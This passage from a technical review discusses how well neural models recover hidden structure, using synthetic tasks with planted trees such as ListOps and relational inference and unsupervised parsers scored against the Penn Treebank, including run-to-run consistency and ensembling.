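A researcher who generates the data can build a known structure into it, train a network without revealing that structure, and check whether the network finds it. Scoring then needs no annotators, and chance performance is easy to calculate. Comparing this network with a second one that receives the true structure can show how much accuracy is lost by having to learn it.

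### Ten points and a hidden tree

Paulus and colleagues drew random spanning trees over ten points and scattered the points on a plane. They then ran a graph-layout algorithm in which all points repel each other and points joined by an edge also attract each other. The network received the positions after each of 10 or 20 steps, but never the edges. In this approach, called *neural relational inference*, the network's encoder produced a graph, and its downstream model predicted the next positions from the current ones and the graph. The training set had 50,000 layouts, each with its own tree.

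The experiment compared three encoders. The first includes or excludes each of the 90 possible directed edges separately, as in the original version of the method. The second selects nine of the 45 possible undirected edges, the right number for a tree, but allows loops and unconnected points. The third uses the relaxed spanning tree.

| Encoder | Precision, 10 steps (%) | Recall, 10 steps (%) | Precision, 20 steps (%) | Recall, 20 steps (%) |
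|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arrows | 48 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Any nine edges | 41 | 41 | 98 | 98 |
| Spanning tree | 91 | 91 | 99 | 99 |

A random tree would score 20% on average, because nine of the 45 possible edges are true. With 10 steps, the tree encoder finds about eight of the nine true edges. The independent encoder finds nearly all of them but adds about as many false ones. Fixing the number of edges without requiring a tree lowers recall sharply and does not improve precision.

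Loops are a likely reason for the gap. If A and B are both joined to C, the layout algorithm pulls both towards C, and over a few steps A and B can seem to attract each other. A spanning tree that contains A–C and B–C cannot also contain the false edge A–B, because the three would form a loop. The independent encoder can add A–B and keep the true edges, which fits its high recall and low precision. The nine-edge encoder can add it too, but then has to drop another edge, possibly a true one. A uniformly random tree over ten points has about eleven pairs of points that share a neighbour, which is at least consistent with the roughly nine false edges that the independent encoder adds, counting opposite arrows as one edge.

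With 20 steps, the network has about twice as many movements to learn from, and joined points have had more time to move together and the others to move apart. The network can then reject most false edges from the positions alone, so the tree constraint adds little.

The tree constraint also helped with NVIL, a score-function gradient estimator that uses a small network to compute its baseline. With 10 steps, NVIL's precision was 83% for trees, 44% for independent arrows and 42% for any nine edges. Three versions of the score-function estimator with simpler baselines reached only 40% to 42% even with trees, so the right constraint is not enough if training fails.

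The 91% also comes from a single selected run, and precision varied widely when Struminsky and colleagues retrained the tree relaxation from different starting points.

### ListOps, a task that requires parsing

Latent-tree models had learned no recognisable grammar from natural language. The models might have been incapable of learning to parse, or the tasks might not have required it. To distinguish these explanations, Nangia and Bowman (2018) designed ListOps, a task that is easy with the right tree and hard without it.

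Each example is a nested expression such as MAX(2, 9, MIN(4, 7), 0), which equals 9. The operations are maximum, minimum, median, and the last digit of the sum. The reference tree joins each operator to its first argument, then joins the result to the second, and so on. Every phrase is therefore a number, a closing bracket or a partly processed list, and a network can summarise a partly processed list in a small amount of memory. A network that reads from left to right must store every unfinished operation, which is a lot to store because the trees have an average depth of 9.6.

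The comparison included an LSTM, a standard network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, and a tree-LSTM, which combines phrases along the true tree. The latent-tree models were RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, both described earlier. All the models trained on 90,000 examples. Averages are over four runs, with standard deviations.

| Model | Best accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | F1 of best run (%) | Average F1 (%) |
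|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-LSTM with true trees | 98.7 | – | 100 | – |
| LSTM | 74.4 | 71.5 ± 1.5 | – | – |
| RL-SPINN | 64.8 | 60.7 ± 2.6 | 71.1 | 39.8 ± 19.4 |
| ST-Gumbel | 61.0 | 57.6 ± 2.9 | 57.3 | 44.5 ± 11.8 |
| Always left-branching | – | – | – | 41.6 |
| Random trees | – | – | – | 24.2 |

Both latent-tree models did worse than the LSTM, which has no tree. RL-SPINN's F1 ranged from 18.5% to 71.1% across runs. On average, its trees were slightly worse than those from the fixed rule of always branching to the left, and ST-Gumbel's were only slightly better. Two runs of the same model agreed with each other hardly more than two random trees would, with a self-F1 of 30.8% for RL-SPINN and 32.3% for ST-Gumbel, compared with 30.1% for random trees.

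Average accuracy and average F1 also rank the two models in opposite orders. For some expressions, a model can get the right answer with a wrong tree. In one example, RL-SPINN grouped three operators together before it reached their arguments, but all three were sums, and the answer was still right.

Training on up to 990,000 examples improved both latent-tree models but did not solve the problem, and they improved more slowly than the LSTM. Nangia and Bowman concluded that the models may be incapable of learning to parse.

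### Similar accuracy from very different graphs

Paulus and colleagues used an easier version of ListOps, without sums and with limits on depth and length. Their network builds a graph over the symbols, passes messages along its edges, and then predicts the answer from the first symbol's representation.

| Latent graph | Accuracy (%) | Edge precision (%) | Edge recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM) | 92.1 | – | – |
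| Independent undirected edges | 89.4 | 20.1 | 45.4 |
| Undirected spanning tree | 91.2 | 33.1 | 47.9 |
| Independent directed edges | 90.1 | 13.0 | 56.4 |
| Arborescence, negative exponential noise | 71.5 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| Arborescence, Gaussian noise | 95.0 | 65.3 | 60.8 |
| Arborescence, Gumbel noise | 95.0 | 75.5 | 71.9 |
| True graph supplied | 98.1 | 100 | 100 |

The independent directed encoder predicts more than four times as many directed edges as the true graph contains, and only 13% of them are correct. Yet its accuracy is within five points of the best arborescence's, which has an edge precision of 75.5%. The arborescence with negative exponential noise has higher edge precision than the independent encoder but is 19 points less accurate, so choosing between these two by accuracy would select the graph with lower precision.

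Accuracy is better evidence of a good graph when it exceeds what a model can achieve without any structure. The LSTM, which uses no graph, reaches 92.1% here, so an accuracy of 90% is no evidence of a good graph. The only learned graphs that gave higher accuracy than the LSTM were the two arborescences with by far the best edges.

In the undirected rows, each edge counts as two arrows, at most one of which can be true, so precision cannot exceed 50%. Recall has no such limit and allows a fairer comparison. It is 47.9% for the undirected spanning tree and 71.9% for the best arborescence.

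The three arborescence models differ only in their noise, but their accuracies range from 71.5% to 95.0%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the lowest accuracy, with exponential noise, to the way the scores enter the distribution. With Gumbel or Gaussian noise, raising an arrow's score shifts its utility and leaves the spread unchanged. With exponential noise, the score multiplies the noise, so the mean and the spread always change together, and an arrow with a low average utility also has a highly variable one. Gumbel and Gaussian noise give the same accuracy. Their precision differs by ten points, but the standard errors are seven and four points, so the ranking is uncertain.

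### What later models changed

*Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin, 2019) kept ST-Gumbel's procedure of merging neighbouring phrases and raised accuracy on the original ListOps to 99.2%, averaged over five runs. The procedure can evidently represent the right trees, so Nangia and Bowman's negative result was due to training.

Havrylov and colleagues attribute this to *coadaptation*. The part of the network that combines phrases learns quickly and adapts to whatever trees the parser produces at first. Even correct trees then earn poor rewards, as they can in RL-SPINN, so training does little to change the parser.

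They made three main changes. They gave the parser its own parameters, separate from those of the combining network. They trained it with the score-function estimator and a *self-critical baseline*, which compares the loss of a sampled tree with the loss of the parser's current highest-scoring tree for the same expression. This avoids penalising a tree just because its expression is long and therefore hard. They also used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on the same sampled trees but limits how much each tree's probability can change. This helps the parser, which learns more slowly than the combining network, keep up.

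| Average accuracy (%) | No baseline | Moving-average baseline | Self-critical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without PPO | 66.2 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| With PPO | 66.5 | 67.5 | 99.2 |

Neither the self-critical baseline nor PPO helped noticeably without the other. With both in place, sharing the parameters again reduced accuracy to 64.7%. Replacing the Adadelta optimiser with Adam lowered the average to 73.0%, although the best run still reached 99.0%.

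Havrylov and colleagues had suspected that ST-Gumbel failed because straight-through gradients are biased. Their results suggest that bias was at most part of the problem, since all six models in the table had unbiased gradients and five of them averaged below 68%.

They inferred from the model's accuracy that it parsed correctly, without comparing the learned trees with the true ones. The inference is stronger here than on the simplified task, because the LSTM reaches only about 74% accuracy. The model also lost little accuracy on expressions of up to 1,000 symbols, though it was trained on expressions of at most 130.

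*Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) compares the learned trees with the true ones. Its model reads from left to right and keeps unfinished phrases in a stack of memory slots. For each new symbol, it computes attention weights that determine how many of those phrases to combine first. The weights stay soft in training and testing, so the model can be trained with ordinary gradients, without sampling. Taking the largest weight at each step gives a hard tree. Accuracy was 99.97% and F1 was 100%, consistently across three runs.

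Part of this success came from the *gated recursive cell*, a new way of combining two phrases. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with an older, simpler cell, accuracy fell to 63.1%. A latent-tree model can therefore fail at ListOps because its downstream model is too weak, even if its method of choosing trees is sound.

On a second task, the same model had to classify the logical relation between two formulas built from *and*, *or* and *not*. Its accuracy hardly varied between runs, but its F1 averaged 84.3% with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. The trees combined consecutive operations in different orders, and Shen and colleagues found that all of these orders were valid ways to compute the answer. The lower F1 therefore reflects differences in structure that do not affect the answer, as with the closing brackets in ListOps, rather than parsing errors.

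*Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023) gives the cleanest comparison of search methods. Its greedy model chooses one merge at a time and trains with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, as ST-Gumbel does. Its beam search model keeps several partial trees, each with a running score. At the end, it averages the trees' vectors for the whole expression, weighted by these scores. The weights have useful gradients, so the parser can learn without a straight-through estimator. All models below use the gated recursive cell, and accuracies are medians of three runs. Training expressions had at most 100 symbols and at most five arguments per operator.

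| Accuracy (%) | Standard test | 900–1,000 symbols | Ten arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trees supplied | 99.9 | 100 | 81.2 |
| Greedy search | 75.0 | 37.5 | 50.9 |
| Beam search | 99.4 | 88.4 | 75.2 |
| Beam search, separate scorer | 99.9 | 99.3 | 82.5 |
| Ordered Memory | 99.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 |

Changing the search and its gradients raised accuracy from 75.0% to 99.4% with the same cell. In the next row, a small separate network scores each candidate merge before the model computes the merged phrase. This was meant to save memory, and peak use on the long expressions fell from 27 to 2.8 gigabytes, but accuracy on them also rose. The change gives the parser its own parameters, as Havrylov and colleagues had done. The separate scorer was not enough by itself, since a greedy model that used it reached 84.2% on the standard test but only 34.4% on the long expressions.

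The last column, with ten arguments per operator, shows that accuracy is only 81.2% even when every tree is correct, so most of the remaining errors come from combining the phrases. The best latent-tree models are about as accurate, which suggests that their trees are good, but Ray Chowdhury and Caragea report no F1 scores on ListOps to confirm this. A later model from the same family, in *Recursion in Recursion* (2023), also works on ListOps and logical inference, where competing models designed for long sequences fail.

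### Planted features

To test L2X, their selector for explaining existing models, Chen and colleagues planted relevant features instead of trees. Each example has ten random numbers, and the probability of a positive label depends on only some of them:

- In the *XOR* data, it depends on the product of features 1 and 2, and neither is informative alone.
- In the *orange skin* data, it depends on the sum of the squares of features 1 to 4.
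- In the *nonlinear additive* data, it depends on −100 sin(2*x*<sub>1</sub>) + 2|*x*<sub>2</sub>| + *x*<sub>3</sub> + exp(−*x*<sub>4</sub>).
- In the *switch* data, feature 1 determines whether the label follows the orange skin rule on features 2 to 5 or the additive rule on features 6 to 9.

Chen and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and used L2X and five other explanation methods to rank the features for each example. They scored each method by the median rank of the true features. L2X did best on the additive and switch data. It tied with two other methods on XOR, and all methods were close to perfect on the orange skin data.

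The switch result is the most relevant to latent structure, because the right subset changes from one example to the next. But the median rank is a lenient measure. If the four true features rank 1, 2, 3 and 10, their median is 2.5, the same as for a perfect ranking of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A selector that keeps the top four features would then miss a true one and still get a perfect score. L2X was also given the correct number of features to select, which would be unknown in a real application.

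In the additive data, it is also unclear which features should count as the true ones. The sine term is so large that feature 1 alone practically determines the label for more than 90% of examples. The other three features are part of the formula, but an explanation that left them out would be reasonable for most examples.

### When the measurement process is known

*Generative Modeling of Discrete Latent Structures via Dynamic Policy Gradients* (Ivanovic, Liu and El-Kebir, 2026) reports strong results on hidden graphs and subsets, but its method, GReinSS, has the large advantage of starting with the exact formula for the probability of an observation given the structure. In the experiments described so far, the network had to learn the structure and its link to the output at the same time, so errors in one could compensate for errors in the other. GReinSS has to learn only the distribution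 over structures.

GReinSS builds a structure step by step and trains with a score-function estimator. The reward for a structure *S* is

$$r(S)=\sum_i\frac{P(X_i\mid S)}{P(X_i)},$$

where *P*(*X*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the current model gives to observation *X*<sub>i</sub>, averaged over structures. With this reward, the gradient estimate follows the true gradient of the log-likelihood.

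The denominator is needed to stop the policy from always building the same structure. Suppose seven observations can come only from structure A and three only from structure B. Without the denominator, building A gives a reward of 7 and building B gives a reward of 3, so the best policy is always to build A. With the denominator, the rewards are 7/*p* for A and 3/(1 − *p*) for B, where *p* is the current probability of A. These are equal at *p* = 0.7, the correct proportion. In the graph experiment, the version without the denominator always predicted an empty graph.

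That experiment used 1,000 hidden directed graphs, each observed through the start and end points of random walks. With only ten walks per graph, GReinSS had a median F1 of 0.891, and every alternative scored below 0.55. However, Ivanovic and colleagues made all the graphs from a single base graph by removing edges whose weights fell below a random threshold. By a rough calculation, predicting the complete base graph every time would give a median F1 of about 0.80. Much of the score could therefore come from learning what the graphs have in common rather than from working out which edges each one lacks.

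The subset experiment has a similar baseline. Each element gives a noisy measurement, centred on 1 if it belongs to the hidden subset and on 0 if it does not. The baseline finds the subset that best fits one observation without using the others, which amounts to keeping every element that measures above 0.5. With 1,000 elements and moderate noise, it had a median F1 of 0.869, compared with 0.938 for GReinSS. The known measurement process accounts for most of the performance, and the learned distribution adds a smaller improvement.

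The third test used real data, so it avoided the artificial regularities of the simulations. Cells can cut and join the RNA copied from one gene in several ways, producing different versions called *isoforms*. Cheap sequencing reads only short fragments, so the isoforms are latent, but expensive long-read sequencing can observe them whole. Ivanovic and colleagues inferred isoforms from short reads for 14,390 genes in 61 tissue samples and compared them with the long-read results. On an error scale from 0 to 1, GReinSS had a lower error than RSEM, a standard method, by at least 0.05 on 46.6% of genes, and a higher error by at least that margin on 9.4%. For the gene MBD2 in one sample, long reads showed two isoforms in proportions of 96% and 4%. GReinSS estimated 92% and 7%, while RSEM gave the main isoform only 18%. The test was possible because biologists understand how fragments arise from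 isoforms and can check the inferred isoforms with long-read sequencing.

### A family that always contains the truth

In every simulated experiment here, the correct structure is among those the model can choose. In the experiment with ten moving points, the tree encoder can only output trees, and the model's reference distribution for its noisy scores is the one that generated the hidden trees. In the simplified ListOps task, the arborescences have the correct root built in.

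If a method cannot find a tree when one exists, the task requires it and data are plentiful, there is little reason to expect it to work on English sentences. Success is harder to generalise, because it shows that training can find the right structure within a suitable family, but not that the same family suits a new problem.

Some of the experiments used families of structures that were too loose, such as independent edges, and those comparisons show how much the constraint contributed. None used a family that excluded the true structure. If the ten points had been joined by twelve edges, a spanning tree's recall could not have exceeded 75%, because it has only nine edges. Every output would still have been a well-formed tree, so nothing in it would have shown that edges were missing.

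Comparing the training objective with that of a looser encoder is also an unreliable way to detect the problem. With 20 steps, the nine-edge encoder and the independent encoder recovered the hidden trees almost equally well, yet their objectives were −1700 and −1340 (higher is better), with standard errors of 320 and 160. A difference of that size may have nothing to do with which edges the encoders found.

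## Learned trees compared with treebanks and across repeated runs

Ordinary sentences come without a known hidden tree, so researchers usually compare learned trees with a *treebank*, a collection of sentences for which linguists have drawn the trees by hand. Most work on English uses the Wall Street Journal articles in the *Penn Treebank*. A latent-tree model may train on the sentences, but the trees are used only to score it.

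The standard measure is *unlabelled F1*, which compares how the model and the treebank group words into phrases, ignoring the type of phrase. A model gets full credit for grouping "not friendly" even if it doesn't label it as an adjective phrase.

### What counts as a good score

Four kinds of tree that need no training serve as baselines. A left-branching tree joins the first two words and then adds one word at a time, and a right-branching tree does the same from the end of the sentence. A balanced tree repeatedly splits the sentence roughly in half, and a random tree merges neighbouring pieces in random order. Right-branching trees can score surprisingly well because English phrases often put a short word before a long continuation, as in "was (not friendly)".

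How well a right-branching tree matches a treebank tree depends on punctuation. If the reference tree is ((the waiter) (was (not friendly))), the right-branching tree (the (waiter (was (not friendly)))) contains two of the reference's three phrases (not counting the whole sentence), for an F1 of 67%. Adding a full stop to the sentence lowers F1 to zero, because the treebank attaches it at the top, outside all the smaller phrases, while every phrase in a right-branching tree runs to the end of the sentence and so includes the full stop.

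Two F1 scores are comparable only if the scoring rules match, and papers differ in how they treat punctuation. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (Kim, Dyer and Rush, 2019) removes it, and right-branching trees score 39.5% in its tests. *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (Drozdov, Verga and colleagues, 2019) keeps it in its main test, where right-branching trees score 16.5%. Papers also differ on whether to count the whole sentence as a phrase, and whether to average F1 over sentences or calculate it from all the phrases pooled together.

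Nearly all these models build binary trees, which also limits their scores. The treebank leaves a phrase such as "the old waiter" flat, with its three words side by side, but a binary tree has to split it, and the extra phrase counts as an error. The best possible binary trees therefore score 84.3% under Kim and colleagues' rules. *Tree-Averaging Algorithms for Ensemble-Based Unsupervised Discontinuous Constituency Parsing* (2024) describes itself as the first unsupervised work to drop the restriction to binary trees, and reports that doing so improves the parses. Supervised parsers, which learn from annotated trees and can build flat phrases, reach about 95% even when the phrase labels must also be correct, according to *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026).

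### Trees learned from a classification task

Williams and colleagues rebuilt ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN, the two tree builders described earlier, in a single codebase. They trained both on almost a million sentence pairs to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They ran each model five times, with different starting points and settings. For comparison, they trained SPINN-NC, which combines phrases exactly as ST-Gumbel does but learns to parse from a conventional parser's trees.

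In the table, accuracy is for the best run on the MultiNLI test set, and the other columns are averages over the five runs. Depth is the average number of steps from the top of the tree to a word.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 on Penn Treebank (%) | Self-F1 (%) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no tree | 69.1 | – | – | – |
| SPINN-NC, trained to parse | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 | 6.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 | 4.1 |
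| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 | 8.6 |
| Random trees | – | 21.3 | 32.6 | 4.4 |
| Balanced trees | – | 21.3 | 100 | 3.9 |

ST-Gumbel was the most accurate model, but its trees were slightly worse than random ones. Its lead over the LSTM is small compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.7 points on the development set. That lead also depended on the layer that gives each word information about its neighbours. Without that layer, ST-Gumbel's accuracy fell to 67.5%, just below SPINN-NC's 67.8%, and its F1 rose to 22.8%, which is still about chance.

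The Penn Treebank is a hard test for models trained on other kinds of text, so SPINN-NC's 54.3% is a fairer target than 95%. But the result doesn't depend on the switch to news articles. On MultiNLI sentences, with reference trees from a conventional parser, SPINN-NC scored 70.5%, ST-Gumbel 23.7% and random trees 27.0%.

RL-SPINN produces consistent trees, but they match left-branching trees with an F1 of 95.0%. A shift-reduce model produces this pattern when it combines the top two items on its stack whenever it can, regardless of the words. A large constant bias towards *reduce* is enough to cause this, and it makes the model roughly equivalent to an ordinary network that reads from left to right. Williams and colleagues could tune RL-SPINN to produce more varied trees, like those in the original work on the model. They got left-branching trees when they chose the settings by task accuracy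 alone, so the task did not favour more syntactic trees.

ST-Gumbel's trees are harder to dismiss, because the trees from two runs agree with each other well above chance. Some of that agreement comes from patterns that have little to do with grammar. The trees are shallow and close to balanced. The model joined the first two words of a sentence 77.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random or balanced trees and 27.7% for the SPINN models. Joining them is right for "the waiter" but wrong for a sentence that begins "Kings frequently". The model joined the last two items about as often, which usually pairs the final word with the full stop. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees may be easier to train with because each word passes through fewer layers before reaching the classifier.

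ST-Gumbel tended to pair a negation word with the word right after it, as in "not friendly", which does look like a linguistic pattern. It did this about 67% of the time, consistently across runs. Without the neighbour layer the pattern was less reliable, but some runs reached 90%. Random trees pair these words 34% of the time and balanced trees 50%. Since ST-Gumbel's trees are nearly balanced, 50% is the more relevant baseline. A plausible reason for the pattern is that negation often determines whether two sentences contradict each other, so the task may reward grouping these words into a sensible phrase. But the pattern is crude, since ST-Gumbel also groups "not at" in "not at all", even though "not at" has no meaning by itself.

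The model recovered only 9.9% of the treebank's prepositional phrases, compared with 16.0% for random trees. In a sentence about students who acted with horror, it made "the students acted with" a phrase, separating "with" from "horror", even though "with horror" is the group of words that can answer "how did the students react?"

### Trees learned by predicting words

Models that learn from the sentences themselves do much better. DIORA, by Drozdov and colleagues, is trained to predict each word from the rest of its sentence. It first works upwards from shorter to longer stretches of neighbouring words, computing an *inside* vector for each. The inside vector for "was not friendly" is an average of two combinations, "was" with "not friendly" and "was not" with "friendly", weighted by learned compatibility scores. DIORA then works back down, computing an *outside* vector for each stretch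 that summarises the rest of the sentence. Training pushes the outside vector of "friendly" to match the vector for "friendly" better than it matches the vectors of randomly drawn words. After training, a dynamic program uses the compatibility scores to find the best tree.

On the test with punctuation, DIORA's F1 averaged 48.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Drozdov and colleagues list ST-Gumbel at 22.8% and RL-SPINN at 13.2% on the same test. A rule that moves the final punctuation mark to the top of the tree raises DIORA's F1 to 55.7%, so misplaced final punctuation accounted for almost seven points of its error.

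Kim and colleagues instead learned a PCFG, a grammar that gives each rewriting rule a probability. Training raises the probability of each sentence, which a dynamic program computes exactly by summing over all the sentence's trees. Researchers had tried this since the early 1990s with poor results. The traditional version, which stores one adjustable number per rule, also did poorly for Kim and colleagues, with an F1 below 35%. In their *neural PCFG*, a network computes the rule probabilities from a vector for each symbol, and F1 rose to 50.8%. Both versions make the same independence assumptions, but the traditional one fitted its training sentences much less well, so poor optimisation probably explains much of the earlier failure.

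Kim and colleagues' *compound PCFG* adds a vector for each sentence that shifts all the rule probabilities together, which can, for example, make different nouns more likely in a sentence about films. It reached 55.2% on average and 60.1% in the best of four runs. Kim and colleagues point out that the result is not strictly unsupervised, because they used annotated validation trees to choose settings such as the number of symbols.

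### Why predicting words yields more syntax

One difference is the amount of feedback. A three-way label carries at most 1.6 bits per pair of sentences. The compound PCFG has a perplexity of 196, which is about 7.6 bits per word, or about 150 bits for a twenty-word sentence. Most of those bits reflect word choice rather than structure, but even a small share of them is more than a label provides.

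The more important difference is probably how much a wrong tree hurts performance. A classifier that combines all the words into one vector can compensate for a bad tree, as its nearly equal accuracy with random trees shows. In a PCFG, words influence one another only through the symbols that connect them in the tree. "She" or "the old man" can replace "the waiter" without changing the rest of the sentence, so a grammar that treats "the waiter" as a phrase can use one symbol for all three and learn only once what tends to follow. A grammar that groups "waiter was" needs a symbol that is useful in far fewer places, and it gives real sentences a lower probability. DIORA is based on a similar hypothesis, that the best compression of a sentence follows its syntax.

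In a footnote, Kim and colleagues report an experiment that effectively tests this explanation. They let the grammar's choice of each word depend on an LSTM run over the preceding words. The model still summed over all trees and learned by predicting words, but it could now predict them without the tree. Its perplexity came close to that of an ordinary neural language model, and its F1 fell to about 25%, well below that of right-branching trees.

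The *unsupervised recurrent neural network grammar* (URNNG), a flexible language model that generates a sentence together with its tree, fits the same pattern. Trained from scratch on text without punctuation, it fails to beat right-branching trees. When Kim and colleagues started it from the compound PCFG's best trees, F1 rose from 60.1% to 66.9%. A model seems to learn syntax from predicting words mainly when it has no easier way to predict them.

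The training methods also differ, in that ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN use one tree at a time and rely on biased or noisy gradients, whereas DIORA and the PCFGs weigh all the trees at once. This difference may matter less than the training objective. *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shayegh, Cao and colleagues, 2023) replicated seven unsupervised parsers, including a DIORA variant that considers only the most probable tree during training. The variant scored 57.0%, close to DIORA's 58.9%.

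### Scores since 2019

Later grammars are much larger than that of Kim and colleagues, which had 30 symbols for phrases. SN-PCFG (2023) has 4,096. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) kept the large inventory but replaced the network that scores the rules with a fixed algebraic operation on the symbols' vectors, which removed 99.94% of the parameters in that part of the model. All scores below are for the Penn Treebank without punctuation.

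| Trees | Mean F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Left-branching | 8.7 |
| Random | 19.2 |
| Right-branching | 39.5 |
| Neural PCFG | 50.8 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.2 |
| DIORA | 58.9 |
| SN-PCFG | 65.1 |
| Holographic PCFG | 64.6 |
| Holographic PCFG, paraphrase objective | 68.1 |
| Best possible binary trees | 84.3 |

*Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (2024) introduced the paraphrase objective because, late in a PCFG's training, a better fit to the sentences is only weakly related to better trees. A large language model first paraphrases each sentence. The parser then learns to prefer trees whose phrases carry a lot of information about the sentence's meaning, which roughly means strings of words that recur in its paraphrases and are rare elsewhere. For example, a paraphrase is likely to keep "with horror" intact, but not "acted with". The objective raises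 even the plain neural PCFG's score from 50.8% to 63.6%. The parser is never trained on trees, but it no longer learns from the raw sentences alone, because the paraphrases come from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text.

English is also a favourable case. The holographic PCFG, trained by likelihood, averages 46.4% over ten other languages, ranging from 33.7% for Basque to 59.5% for Japanese, against an average ceiling of 70.9%. Yamaki and colleagues tuned its settings on English and reused them for the other languages, which may account for some of the difference. The original neural PCFG scores 17.0% on Swedish, below the 30.4% obtained by always branching to the right.

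### Training the same model again

Runs of the same model can score similarly against a treebank yet produce different trees. Shayegh and colleagues compared three DIORA runs that all scored between 59% and 61% against the treebank, and found that any two agreed at only 74% to 75%, so about a quarter of the phrases changed from run to run. For the compound PCFG, self-F1, which measures agreement between runs, is 66.8%.

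A model can be more consistent across runs but less accurate. PRPN, an earlier language model with a built-in mechanism for trees, has a self-F1 of 82.3%, but its F1 against the treebank is 47.3%, eight points below the compound PCFG's. PRPN's trees are also closer to right-branching ones, and this shared tendency makes it easier for runs to agree.

Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained each of three architectures three times on the same 100 million tokens of English, changing only the starting parameters and the order of the training data between runs. Two of the architectures, StructFormer and UDGN, learn a graph of links between words and use it to steer the network's attention. The third, GPST, learns binary phrase trees and uses them to generate the sentence.

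The learned structures changed a lot from run to run. The trees from the three GPST runs had F1 scores of 16.4%, 29.9% and 39.8% against trees that always branch left, so even the general direction of branching differed between runs. One StructFormer run linked 48% of words to the word before and 32% to the word after, while another linked 32% to the word before and 51% to the word after.

More training would probably not have made the runs agree more, because each had settled on a different set of structures early in training. From about 50,000 steps onwards, structures taken 1,000 steps apart in the same run agreed at 87% or more for every architecture.

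Ambiguity in English could explain the variation, so Arps and colleagues also used artificial languages of nested brackets, where the correct structure is known. GPST was consistent across runs on these languages, but UDGN was inconsistent in at least one, where some brackets leave their type open, just as "fish" can be singular or plural. Two UDGN runs linked 49.5% and 47.6% of the brackets correctly, and the third linked 78.4%. The two weaker runs agreed with each other on 82% of the links, so they had learned much the same structure, though about half of it was wrong.

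Arps and colleagues then tested whether the models rank grammatical English sentences above ungrammatical ones, such as "Angela likes Connie" over "Angela like Connie". A plain transformer, which doesn't build trees, did so 76.3% of the time overall. The three models that build explicit trees scored lower, with StructFormer at 73.5%, GPST at 72.4% and UDGN at 69.8%. GPST did beat the transformer in four of the twelve categories, including subject-verb agreement, and it was the best model on bracket strings longer than those it had trained on.

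Kemal and Lieck's runs, mentioned earlier, varied the most. They differed only in the seed, but their *parse validity*, the share of trees that the grammar allows, ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. The model compresses a sentence into one vector by merging neighbouring words and phrases, and the artificial grammar has 19 words and sentences of two to eight words. The median run in each batch of 24 scored between 0.24 and 0.55, about as well as always branching right, which scores 0.42.

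It is unclear why DIORA varies so much less. Kemal and Lieck suspect that passing the whole sentence through a single vector makes their model unstable, but they have not tested this. The holographic PCFG's results depended heavily on a constraint that fixes the strength of every frequency component in the symbols' vectors, which stops the vectors from growing without limit. F1 varied by only 0.4 points between seeds with the constraint, but three of five likelihood-trained runs fell below 24% without it.

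### Combining several parsers

If separate runs make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the mistakes out. Shayegh and colleagues look for the tree that shares the most phrases with the trees of all the parsers. Suppose three parsers give these trees:

- (((the waiter) was) (not friendly))
- (the (waiter (was (not friendly))))
- ((the waiter) ((was not) friendly))

"The waiter", "not friendly" and "was not friendly" each appear in two of the three trees, and every other phrase appears once. The tree ((the waiter) (was (not friendly))) contains all three of these phrases, so it gets six votes, while each of the original trees gets five. None of the parsers produced this highest-scoring tree, but a dynamic program finds it without listing all the possible trees.

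Combining seven different parsers in this way gave an F1 of 70.4%, compared with 62.9% for the best of the seven. Picking the most typical of the seven trees, without building a new one, gave 66.3%. When Shayegh and colleagues combined the best run of each parser and trained a single model on the result, that model reached 72.8%.

DIORA, its single-tree variant and the compound PCFG had nearly equal scores against the treebank, but their agreement with one another was only 56% to 64%, lower than the agreement among three runs of DIORA. In all seven comparisons, combining different parsers improved F1 more than combining repeated runs of one parser.

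Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, redesigned the neural PCFG because it wastes many of its symbols on nearly identical rules. On its own, the redesigned grammar scored only 46.2%. When trees from three other unsupervised parsers guided its training, a version with 90 phrase symbols reached 70.2%, higher than the published score of any of the three. A 30-symbol version guided by the treebank's own trees reached 73.7%, so better guide trees could have added little.

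Kemal and Lieck had only repeated runs of one model, most of them poor, so they first had to identify the good runs without looking at the true trees. They ranked the 24 runs in a batch by how often each produced exactly the same tree as the others, kept the top eight, let these vote on phrases, and trained a new model on the resulting trees. Over seven batches, the new models' validity averaged 0.93 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. The ranking worked because failed runs failed in different ways. Across 96 runs, the rank correlation between a run's agreement with the others and its validity was 0.86.

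Voting on phrases worked better than voting on whole trees. In one batch, the good runs agreed on most phrases but chose different valid trees. Voting on whole trees split their support and gave a validity of 0.62, while voting on phrases gave 0.89. Still, the combined trees never beat the best single run in their batch, so the benefit of combining runs was reliability. Kemal and Lieck decided to keep eight runs when they already knew how the options scored against the true grammar. A rule they had fixed in advance on another grammar lowered average validity by about 0.05.

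### Whether the models follow a different grammar

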